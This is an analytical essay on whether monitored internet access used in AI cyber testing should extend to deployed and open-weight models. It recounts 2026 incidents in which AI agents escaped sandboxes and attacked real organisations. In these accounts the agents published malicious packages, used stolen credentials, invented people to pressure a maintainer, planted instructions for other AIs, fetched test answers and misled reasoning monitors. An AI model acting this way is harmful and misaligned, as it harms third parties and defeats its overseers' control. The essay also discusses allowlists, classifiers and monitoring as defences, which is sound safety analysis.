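# Whether monitored access during AI testing should continue in deployment and in open-weight releases

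## Structured access, monitored internet access and open weights

Companies that build advanced AI models run evaluations before release, testing what a model can do or tends to do, and many also bring in outside evaluators. Testers often switch off some of the model's safeguards to see the full extent of its abilities. Hacking evaluations usually test an agent, which is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. An agent with a command line can damage other computers, so testers confine it to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, publishes sandboxing software. In AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, any code that a model writes runs inside the sandbox, which limits what the code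 can reach.

In the summer of 2026, models from at least three companies reached the open internet during such tests and broke into the systems of real organisations. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox and stolen confidential information from another company's servers. The victim was Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing AI models. Models from Anthropic and Meta got out in separate incidents, through test environments that mistakenly gave them access to real systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case in one of AISI's own tests, which deliberately gave agents internet access.

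By late August, security specialists were debating whether test sandboxes should have an internet connection at all. TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) noted that connecting them would reverse a generation of practice, since engineers have always sealed sandboxes to stop malware and other untrusted software from doing harm outside. Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, argued that nobody can measure a model's hacking ability without conditions close to a real attack, and real attackers use the internet. Irregular has a stake in the debate because its own misconfigured environments had let models out. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, thought testers had already settled the question by running models on the internet, deliberately or by accident. CyberScoop's *Irregular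 says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* recorded criticism from security professionals that the companies had failed to design their sandboxes securely, which points to more secure sandboxes as the remedy.

The two sides were closer than the headlines made them look, because hardly anyone wanted an unsupervised connection. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its own account of what went wrong, Irregular asks for "controlled internet access". AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after it had tightened its controls on internet access and begun to monitor tests in real time. OpenAI said it would watch its most capable unreleased models more closely, aiming to alert safety staff to worrying behaviour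 within 30 minutes. The field was moving towards monitored internet access, in which a model reaches the internet only through a channel that records its requests and can block them.

### Two questions the debate left open

The debate concerned models in tests. Irregular asked for common standards on internet access during "pre-deployment evaluations". The Australian government's guidance of November 12, *Securing AI testing environments*, explains how organisations can contain and monitor the agents they test. It expressly excludes production environments, the live systems in which agents do real work, though a companion publication covers the broader risks of deploying agents. The debate did not settle whether monitoring should continue in every deployment, once customers or the developer's own staff start using the model. Nor did it settle whether anyone could require monitoring for open-weight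 models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and alter.

The logic of testing gives one reason to continue monitored access in deployment. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) argues that the meaning of a test result depends on where the experiment's boundary lay. The paper proposes a weakest-link rule, under which a claim about how a system will behave in deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. If a model behaved well behind a monitored connection, that is evidence about the model and the connection together. If the connection is removed at release, the evidence no longer covers the system customers use.

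A released model with its safeguards on may need less monitoring than a model under test, if monitoring in tests makes up for safeguards that testers have lowered. OpenAI (2026), in its account of two of the summer's incidents, stressed that the testers had lowered the models' safeguards and that the results did not reflect how its models ordinarily behave in public use. This is a good argument where a safeguard would have stopped the action, but a weaker one where a model mistook a real system for part of its exercise, as Irregular says happened in its tests, because a safeguard against malicious users may not catch a model's mistake about where its task ends.

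The second question matters because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays about this size, people will be able to download models with the abilities that testers now work hard to contain within a year.

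Requiring anything of such models has drawbacks, though. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that the US government should promise not to ban models with sophisticated cyber abilities, since defenders would otherwise turn to Chinese and other models. This argument applies to bans and weakened models, whereas a connection that only keeps records removes no abilities. But a connection that also blocks some actions does hinder defenders, and they can download a model that comes without one. AISI, Britain's main testing body, offers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to help developers work out good practice that could later inform formal standards, but adds that it is not seeking to mandate requirements.

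### Who may use a model, and what the model may reach

Structured access means letting people use a model only through a service its developer controls, so that the developer can limit, monitor and withdraw that use. It governs what passes between a person and the model, whereas monitored internet access governs what passes between the model and everyone else. Either can exist without the other. A company might vet every customer carefully but give its agent unmonitored access to the web, while a hobbyist who runs a model from downloaded weights might filter its internet traffic very strictly.

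The summer's incidents show why the difference matters. OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face while its own staff were using them. It is hard to imagine tighter control over who may use a model, but the harm came through the models' access to the internet.

The idea of structured access comes from Toby Shevlane, then a researcher at the University of Oxford. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defines it as using technical and often bureaucratic means to construct "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The interaction must prevent the user from doing harm with the system, deliberately or accidentally, and from getting round the controls by modifying or reproducing the system.

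Shevlane described use controls for the first requirement. Some are built into the software, such as training a model so that it never learns a dangerous skill. Others are procedural. For example, a developer who does not want a language model to give medical diagnoses can leave medical text in the training data but turn away customers who plan to use the model for diagnosis. The second requirement is needed because the first does little on its own. If a developer publishes the model's weights and training code, a user can retrain the model to learn whatever the developer left out.

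Shevlane thought a developer could not publish most of a system and hold back only the dangerous part, and gave the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose makers worried about offensive output. They released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could get nothing out of it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. Shevlane argued that with "how to" information of this sort, there is no point at which a user knows enough to do the good things but too little to do the bad ones. Information also spreads easily, and nobody can take it back.

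Shevlane therefore prefers cloud services, in which the model stays on the provider's servers (a hosted model) and people use it through an app or a programming interface (API). The provider can see how people use the model, block those who break the rules, set quotas, offer different customers different levels of access, and change any of this later. It can also withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. Users have no copy of the model to tamper with. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which was open to approved users on condition that they avoided uses such as spam.

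Developers have far fewer ways to control access to a self-hosted model, one that runs on hardware its user controls. Shevlane called structured access in that setting "an uphill struggle", though not a hopeless one. The chapter lists research on making weights useless without a secret key, or so sensitive to change that further training ruins them, and it mentions licence keys that expire. But a model released with such locks is no longer open-weight in the ordinary sense, because anyone is supposed to be able to alter an open-weight model. Even with the locks, the developer can't directly monitor what people do with the model. Shevlane writes in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that developers who release models openly commonly have no way of knowing how people are using them or of preventing risky uses.

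One objection is that structured access gives AI companies a great deal of power. Shevlane accepted this concern but argued that governments or independent bodies could set the rules that a provider enforces. Shevlane also questioned whether open release spreads power in the way people suppose, since each downloader can use the model as they like but has no say over how others use it. That seems right, but it does not fully answer the objection, because OpenAI set the rules for GPT-3 itself. The concern is stronger for monitored internet access in deployment, where the record would show what a customer's agent did all day. Outside scrutiny of the models is also difficult, and *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) later examined how much access independent researchers need.

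### Where a safeguard can sit

Shevlane's chapter dealt mostly with models that return text to a person. An agent involves more components, and a safeguard can be built into the weights, the software that serves the model, or the network around it.

Suppose someone asks an agent to install a software package, a bundle of code shared through a public registry. The weights turn the request into a command. The serving software, which loads the weights and handles inputs and outputs, passes the command to a computer. The computer then contacts the registry and downloads the package.

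A safeguard in the weights is a tendency that the model acquired in training. For example, when asked to install a known piece of malware, the model refuses and issues no command. The safeguard is part of the weights file, so every copy of the file includes it. However, the model may not always refuse, and fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model, can remove the safeguard.

Classifiers usually run in the serving software. A classifier is a separate program that flags or blocks dangerous requests, outputs or actions. For example, a classifier could read the install command and block it if the package is a hacking tool. Because the classifier is separate, whoever controls the serving software can turn it off without changing the model. In its July test, AISI disabled the classifiers for cyber misuse to measure what the models could do without them. Providers also use the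 serving software to keep logs and close accounts.

The typical network safeguard is an allowlist, a list of the only internet addresses a model may reach. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a guide to the settings of its coding agent Codex, includes a ready-made list of sites from which programmers commonly download packages. With only that list in place, the agent can install packages from a listed registry but can't reach an unlisted site. The block applies whatever the agent's reason for the request, and whether or not a refusal or a classifier should have stopped it earlier. The weakness is that an allowlist also ignores the purpose of requests to permitted sites. In August the testing firm Frontier Security evaluated Kimi, an open-weight model, behind an allowlist meant for package maintenance. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration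 and evidence* reports that the list left the code-sharing site GitHub within reach, and that the model obtained the answers to the test instead of solving it. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, blamed the model's lack of guardrails. He may be right, but the allowlist was too broad for the evaluation regardless of which model was being tested.

A person who downloads the weights receives the first of these safeguards but not the other two, because the file contains no classifier, allowlist or log. Anyone can obtain these separately. Microsoft's *AI Guardrails Implementation in a Disconnected Environment* describes how one team, working without cloud services, compared the speed and error rates of several moderation models and chose a small one, Llama-Guard-3-1B, to run alongside its main model. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to control which external APIs* advertises a tool that blocks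 outgoing connections to any destination the operator hasn't listed and can also restrict which programs may open connections. In both cases, the person running the model has to choose the safeguard, install it and leave it on.

A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers controls the first two safeguards, but the agent may be working on a customer's laptop, where the customer controls the network. Open-weight models often run on the servers of a company that rents them out, and that company can add a classifier. So a rule that open-weight models must have monitored internet access has to apply to someone who runs the model, not only to the weights file.

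OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, inference providers (services that host and run models), deployers (organisations that offer models or applications to end users) and users each to secure the systems they control. A regulator can usually contact at least one company about a hosted agent. But someone who runs downloaded weights at home is host, deployer and user at once, and the developer cannot see what happens on that person's machine.

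## Tests run with internet access: the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular

In July 2026, both AISI and Irregular learned that models in their tests had acted against real people and organisations. This happened even though an evaluator should find a model's internet access easier to control than anyone else does. It sets the task, runs the computer, owns the network and can block something without customers complaining.

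### AISI's deliberate connection

AISI's agents worked on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. An agent gets a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data on the network, and works on it alone over many steps. AISI compared a new range with an existing one by running seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. Virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, kept the agents away from AISI's other systems. But AISI left the internet open so that the agents could download tools freely, as a capable human attacker would, and it had the model developers' permission to switch off their cyber classifiers.

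On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and ended every run within an hour. Staff then reviewed the transcripts and found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes, but the maintainer refused. The model also sent harmful files and messages to real people and tried to plant instructions for other AI systems to follow. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, and that no technical barrier was in place if they missed something.

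Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, across nine runs. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

There are good reasons not to expect the alarming rate of one run in five elsewhere. One is that the runs were not independent. An agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol also reused access that another developer's agent had left exposed. AISI traced most of the 19 actions to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The nine runs are therefore weaker evidence than nine agents going wrong independently would have been.

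The test conditions were also unusual. The agents were instructed to attack a target, their classifiers were off, and nobody monitored them in real time. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable unless the agent went beyond the task. Few of these conditions apply when someone asks a released model to repair a web page. AISI says that it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts, and that it has no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

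### What AISI blamed and what it changed

AISI's explanation is that the agent kept looking for ways to reach a hard goal, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving people. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards such behaviour, so the faulty prompts probably made it worse. But the prompts can't be the whole cause, because the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

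The other causes lay in AISI's own controls. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and did not foresee that they would use it to approach real people. Its general security monitoring detected the activity only afterwards. Monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked it sooner. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

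OpenAI reports that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but gave no rules for using the internet. AISI had not thought such rules clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is supposed to make a model act as its developers intend. Adding them is sensible, but depending on them would be a mistake. The Australian guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns organisations against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards.

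AISI staff must now justify internet access for a cyber range each time, whereas ranges previously had it by default. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Besides real-time monitoring, it promised checks that the agent can solve each task by the intended route. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. AISI described the changes it had made by October 1 as the first phase.

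AISI's second October update dealt with the model's behaviour. In August, AISI could not say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and ran the model in it again. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the evaluation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results, though the problem was most marked in Mythos 5. Anthropic also called the behaviour severe in its own analysis of the incident, as Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*.

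These findings make an honest misunderstanding a less convincing explanation. If a model attacks even when it can state that real people would suffer, telling it more clearly what is real may not stop it. The investigation is limited because the researchers observed the model in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the setting may be simulated. That seems right for Mythos 5, which had behaved the same way on the real internet.

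### Irregular's accidental connection

Irregular had intended to keep its tests offline. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cyber evaluation runs for cases in which Claude models had got online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents across six runs, all involving Irregular's test environments. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies.

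In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model compromised a third organisation's application but stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and another environment from the same partner.

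Two other developers had the same problem. Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that OpenAI models had exploited a real website during its tests, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) named Meta as the third company. Developers hire outside testers partly for a check independent of their own work, but these three shared one tester, so its mistake affected all of them.

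Irregular and Anthropic differ on how far the problem went. Irregular traces it to a single evaluation scenario, in which a fictional company's name happened to match a real domain, and maintains that the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue. Anthropic says each of its three incidents took place in a different scenario. By its account, the matching name explains only the attacks by Opus 4.7, while the open internet connection made all the incidents possible.

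Irregular puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's first count is consistent with this, at six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. The share for Mythos 5 in AISI's test was roughly 5,000 times as high. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic looked for break-ins at real organisations, whereas AISI included any action beyond the limits of the test. Anthropic's total also covers several models and many runs in which the agent had no trouble with its task. Even so, a gap that large suggests that the rate depends heavily on the test. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built with no solution inside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. No single figure from these tests could serve as an estimate of the rate in customers' use.

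The incidents were rare, but they were not harmless and were hard to find. Evaluators run thousands of simulations before each release, often within two or three days, and Irregular says the problems usually began hundreds of steps into a run. The two affected organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed anything. The January incident came to light only in August.

Irregular's main explanation is that the models believed they were in a simulation. In July Anthropic largely agreed and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it withdrew much of that in a later assessment. Opus 4.7 had correctly recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it was allowed to attack anyway. Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed parts of the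 run with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has an agreement with Anthropic to conduct its own investigation of the incidents.

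### Whether realistic tests need the internet

Despite what happened, Irregular argues for controlled internet access in some tests. It worries that a test without the internet will make a model look weaker than it is. Developers use test results to decide how strong a model's safeguards should be. If a model fails an offline test because it lacks a program that anyone can download, the developer may conclude that the model cannot carry out the attack and release it with light safeguards. An attacker could then supply the program in a minute.

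The reasoning is sound but limited, and AISI has measured a similar effect with a different restriction. Evaluators usually cap how much computing power an agent can use, and AISI found that raising the caps changed how difficult a task agents could solve. Irregular's post includes no comparable measurement for internet access. Access can also make a model look stronger than it is, as it did when Kimi fetched the answers in Frontier Security's test. Irregular promised a white paper on best practice in August, and OpenAI planned to contribute. It is unclear whether the paper has come out.

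Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models offline during tests is a matter of "basic control measures". This criticism of Irregular is hard to answer. The firm can't argue that internet access made the tests more realistic, because it had meant to run them offline. The accident also revealed little about the models' abilities, since Irregular itself says that the site lacked several common protections and that most leading models could easily exploit it. But Mittelsteadt's point leaves open what an evaluator should do when it has a reason to allow internet access, as AISI did.

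A realistic copy of the internet might meet the evaluator's needs without the danger. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on a stored version of the web, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). Whether a copy is good enough for testing depends on the test's purpose. AISI gave its agents internet access mainly so they could download tools, and an evaluator could instead put a large collection of tools inside the sandbox. A copy is less useful when an attack depends on live services or on people who answer messages, but those are also the parts of the internet where a model can do the most harm to outsiders who never agreed to the test.

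Simulated copies can also reveal bad behaviour. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But such results are hard to interpret. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI incident, its newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real systems. The real incidents, by contrast, exposed a problem that Anthropic's audits before release had missed.

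Better copies might make the original mistake easier to repeat. The unreleased research model in Anthropic's third incident spent a long time checking whether its connection was genuine, and decided that it was on a full replica of the internet. That conclusion was strange at the time, but it will be more reasonable if developers regularly put models inside good replicas. Evaluators can still use copies, but they also need a sealed network and cannot count on the model to notice when it has reached the real internet.

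Irregular sells realistic tests, which adds to its stake in the debate and is a reason to ask for measurements. Its argument still deserves consideration, because AISI, a government body with nothing to sell, had opened the connection for much the same reason. Irregular's recent practice may be more informative. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor in August that the firm had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it had a new process for containing them. Irregular has since evaluated GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks and concludes that offensive use of it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. If Irregular ran those tests offline, it could recognise a dangerous model without the internet, at least on tasks where the model got the maximum score.

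Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, a cyber evaluation should run without internet access, with an outside connection only to the model itself. Testers should verify this before every evaluation, have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, tell it what is in and out of scope, and monitor its reasoning, actions and network activity throughout. When a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. This compromise seems better than a total ban or open access, because it lets testers go online only with working monitoring in place. Under this rule, Irregular's argument still applies to tests that need a connection.

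### What follows for released models

Even if some tests need internet access, it doesn't follow that a released model should have it, with or without monitoring. Irregular argues that testers should see what a model can do with the internet because attackers will have it. Irregular thus takes the conditions of use as given and recommends a test that matches them. If a provider runs an agent behind a strict allowlist that customers cannot change, a realistic test has the same allowlist. For an open-weight model, the tester has to assume that some users will have an unrestricted connection.

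The causes of the incidents are a better guide to deployment than the argument about realism, and some are common outside tests. Customers give agents tasks that turn out to be harder than expected, or impossible as stated. Agents also work for long periods with nobody watching, which is why AISI (2026), in its account of the October investigation, considers the findings important beyond evaluation. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, went further and said these technologies need "real-time oversight" during both development and use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

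However, an ordinary customer does not order the model to attack anything, and the released model has its safeguards on. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model on general release, would have blocked all three of the main incidents, and that a separate set of classifiers in its coding product would have blocked two. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources, and found no further incident as severe as the four it knew of. This is fairly strong evidence that a safeguarded model doesn't need all the restrictions of a hacking test. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of harm, since a cyber classifier is designed to detect cyberattacks. In a simulated business test, for example, Fable 5 had reasoned its way into fixing prices.

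Anthropic's rules reflect this evidence. The practices for testers do not apply to customers who use safeguarded models such as Fable 5. But Anthropic is preparing companion practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards for them, as it did in the tests. So Anthropic bases its decision about who needs extra controls more on whether the safeguards are on than on whether the model is in testing or in use. This approach is sensible, but it has an awkward consequence for open-weight models. Their users can switch the safeguards off, so by the same logic these models most need a monitored connection.

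In one respect, monitoring may be easier in deployment than in a test. In a hacking test the model is supposed to attack, so ordinary security tools raise alarms constantly, and the monitor has to tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones. Irregular compares this to finding a needle in "a highly suspicious haystack". An agent assigned to update a company's website should not be attacking anyone, so an attack would stand out. But deployment also produces far more traffic to watch, and much of it is private.

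A monitor's effectiveness also depends on what it reads. Anthropic tested monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A network block doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, so it would have been harder to mislead in this way. A log of the model's actions has the same advantage, although it helps only afterwards. Anthropic could find the January break-in seven months later because it had kept the transcripts, but a person who runs downloaded weights at home need not keep any.

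## OpenAI's different controls for training, testing and customer use

AISI and Irregular leave open whether the controls used in testing are also needed for customers. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face shows the opposite problem, because OpenAI's own test lacked safeguards that its customers already had.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models. On July 8 the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and from July 11 to July 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until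 July 19. It told Hugging Face the next day and went public on July 21. The models had also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, but the incident did not affect customers' data or OpenAI's products.

### Safeguards that the test lacked

When a customer uses one of OpenAI's models as an agent, classifiers block dangerous hacking requests. A system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's request, encourages it to stay within bounds. The model runs in a harness, the software that connects it to its tools and returns the results. In Codex, customers can also turn on automatic review, in which a second model checks actions that need special permission before they run, and either blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them.

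The models in the July test had none of this protection. Nobody monitored their written reasoning either, although OpenAI already monitored this reasoning in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had considered training and internal use the riskiest because they can combine capable models with tools and access to sensitive systems. The hacking test also gave capable models tools, and it ran with lower safeguards.

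OpenAI had left the classifiers off, as testers of hacking ability often do. OpenAI says in its technical report that they would have flagged the test's high-risk answers as unsafe. But that means they would have flagged the exercise itself, which doesn't show that they could tell a permitted attack from the one on Hugging Face.

Monitoring is different because it doesn't make the model less capable, so a tester can keep it on and still measure everything the model can do. Automatic review is a harder case because a reviewer that blocks risky steps might also block attacks that the test allows.

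### What the after-the-fact estimates show

After the incident, OpenAI estimated what its usual safeguards would have done. It built a new evaluation to measure how often a model compromises systems outside the limits of the hacking test, then compared the short, generic system prompts it gives research models with the harness and system prompt customers get. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the customer setup could reduce the tendency to attack to below 1% of its baseline. The technical report gives this result for Codex's harness and prompt, whereas the summary OpenAI published the same day reports a more than 100-fold drop with ChatGPT's. The figures agree, but it is unclear whether they come from one experiment or two.

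This is a large effect, and OpenAI found it in a difficult setting, with the model still working on hacking tasks. But OpenAI gave only a relative figure, without a baseline. If a model went out of bounds in one run in five, a hundredfold drop would leave one run in 500, which is still several cases in a few thousand runs. OpenAI also changed the harness and the prompt together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused the drop.

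The result is a concern for open-weight models because the weights do not include the harness or the system prompt. If much of a model's good behaviour depends on the software and instructions around it, someone who downloads a similar model and runs it with a bare prompt may see behaviour closer to that in the July test than to what customers see. This is only an inference, since OpenAI's experiment did not involve open weights. A company that releases weights could check it by running a similar evaluation with and without its recommended setup.

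OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This shows that the reviewer can detect such actions, but not what would have happened if it had blocked them. One blocked step might have ended the attack, or the models, which rarely stopped working on a task, might have taken another route. The reviewer's usefulness also depends on how many harmless actions it flags, since people tend to switch off a tool that keeps interrupting them.

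The estimate for monitoring is that the current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had used its investigation's findings to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, the estimate partly measures how well it finds behaviour OpenAI already knew about. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. An internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 still did not see how serious the models' behaviour was.

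A real case is better evidence than any of these replays. On September 20, an agent in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. The monitoring therefore worked well on a case that OpenAI had not studied beforehand, but the human response was slow.

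Outsiders may soon be able to check such estimates. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announces that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

### How the rules changed between July and November

The gap in July reflects an old habit of treating public release as the moment when a model becomes dangerous. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while its developer still keeps it private. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model in secret, or an agent may pursue goals that nobody intended, even during training. Testing before release suits cars and toys because their main risk is to the buyer. METR still wanted AI models tested before release,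 but it also asked developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, monitor that use, and tell the public how they manage the risks.

The July break-in supports METR's argument because a model that OpenAI never planned to release harmed another company. It also complicates the call for earlier testing, because the harm happened during a test. A developer that tests earlier has to contain models with less safety training.

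The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only for models at Critical, its highest level of dangerous ability. *Path to Astra*, from September 1, 2026, describes Astra as the first model at that level, so neither of the July models had officially reached it.

In August OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards) that involve tools. For Astra, the rule covers every use with tools. Small detectors monitor the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and full sequence of actions.

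The 30-minute target for alerting staff starts when the monitoring system flags the activity, not when the model acts. After a top-priority alert, staff have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before OpenAI expects them to pause the work. An agent could carry on for an hour after the system flagged it, even if everyone met their targets. That is much shorter than the 11 days OpenAI took to notice that the models had reached the internet in July, but it is still a long time for an agent that is breaking into a company.

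OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). This is close to what METR had asked for, because a run can come months before anyone outside the company uses the model.

OpenAI adopted its strictest network rule in October. Its August plan had kept high-risk work off the live internet but let some other research fetch live pages, case by case. After the September incident, the company moved frontier training offline, where it uses the stored copy of the web that Kitson reported. A model can look up a saved page, but it can't log in to the real site, post on it or attack it. In *OpenAI Says It's Cutting Off Internet Access For Frontier Model Training*, Campbell (2026) linked the change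 to a series of incidents.

A stored copy of the web protects outsiders only as long as the model can't reach the real one. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. It is better for OpenAI to find these itself, but they are a reason to keep monitoring models that are supposedly offline.

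### Controls at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's path from training to release into research, use by employees and use by customers. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

| Stage | Live internet | Main protections | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | No, for frontier training | Isolation and monitoring | All frontier models |
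| Use by employees | Yes, along with company systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | All frontier models |
| Use by customers | Depends on the product and its settings | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation | Most uses |

In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation because it thinks alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm. According to 日本時事新聞, the company gives three reasons for making its research controls the strictest. The models have not finished their safety training and reviews. Research can also involve much larger groups of agents than a public product does, such as the 10,000 agents it used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. In training, models take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.

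If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. If Control Room itself fails, frontier research models stop producing output. This default is sensible because a model that disabled Control Room could otherwise keep producing output.

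Once OpenAI employees start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests whether the model tries to bypass security restrictions and whether monitors can detect misbehavior. The same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons apply to employees and the public. OpenAI also monitors everything its frontier models do for employees, looking especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

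On July 20, OpenAI described a new model that often kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. Limited use inside the company had revealed failures that earlier tests missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, because steps that look harmless one at a time may be dangerous together.

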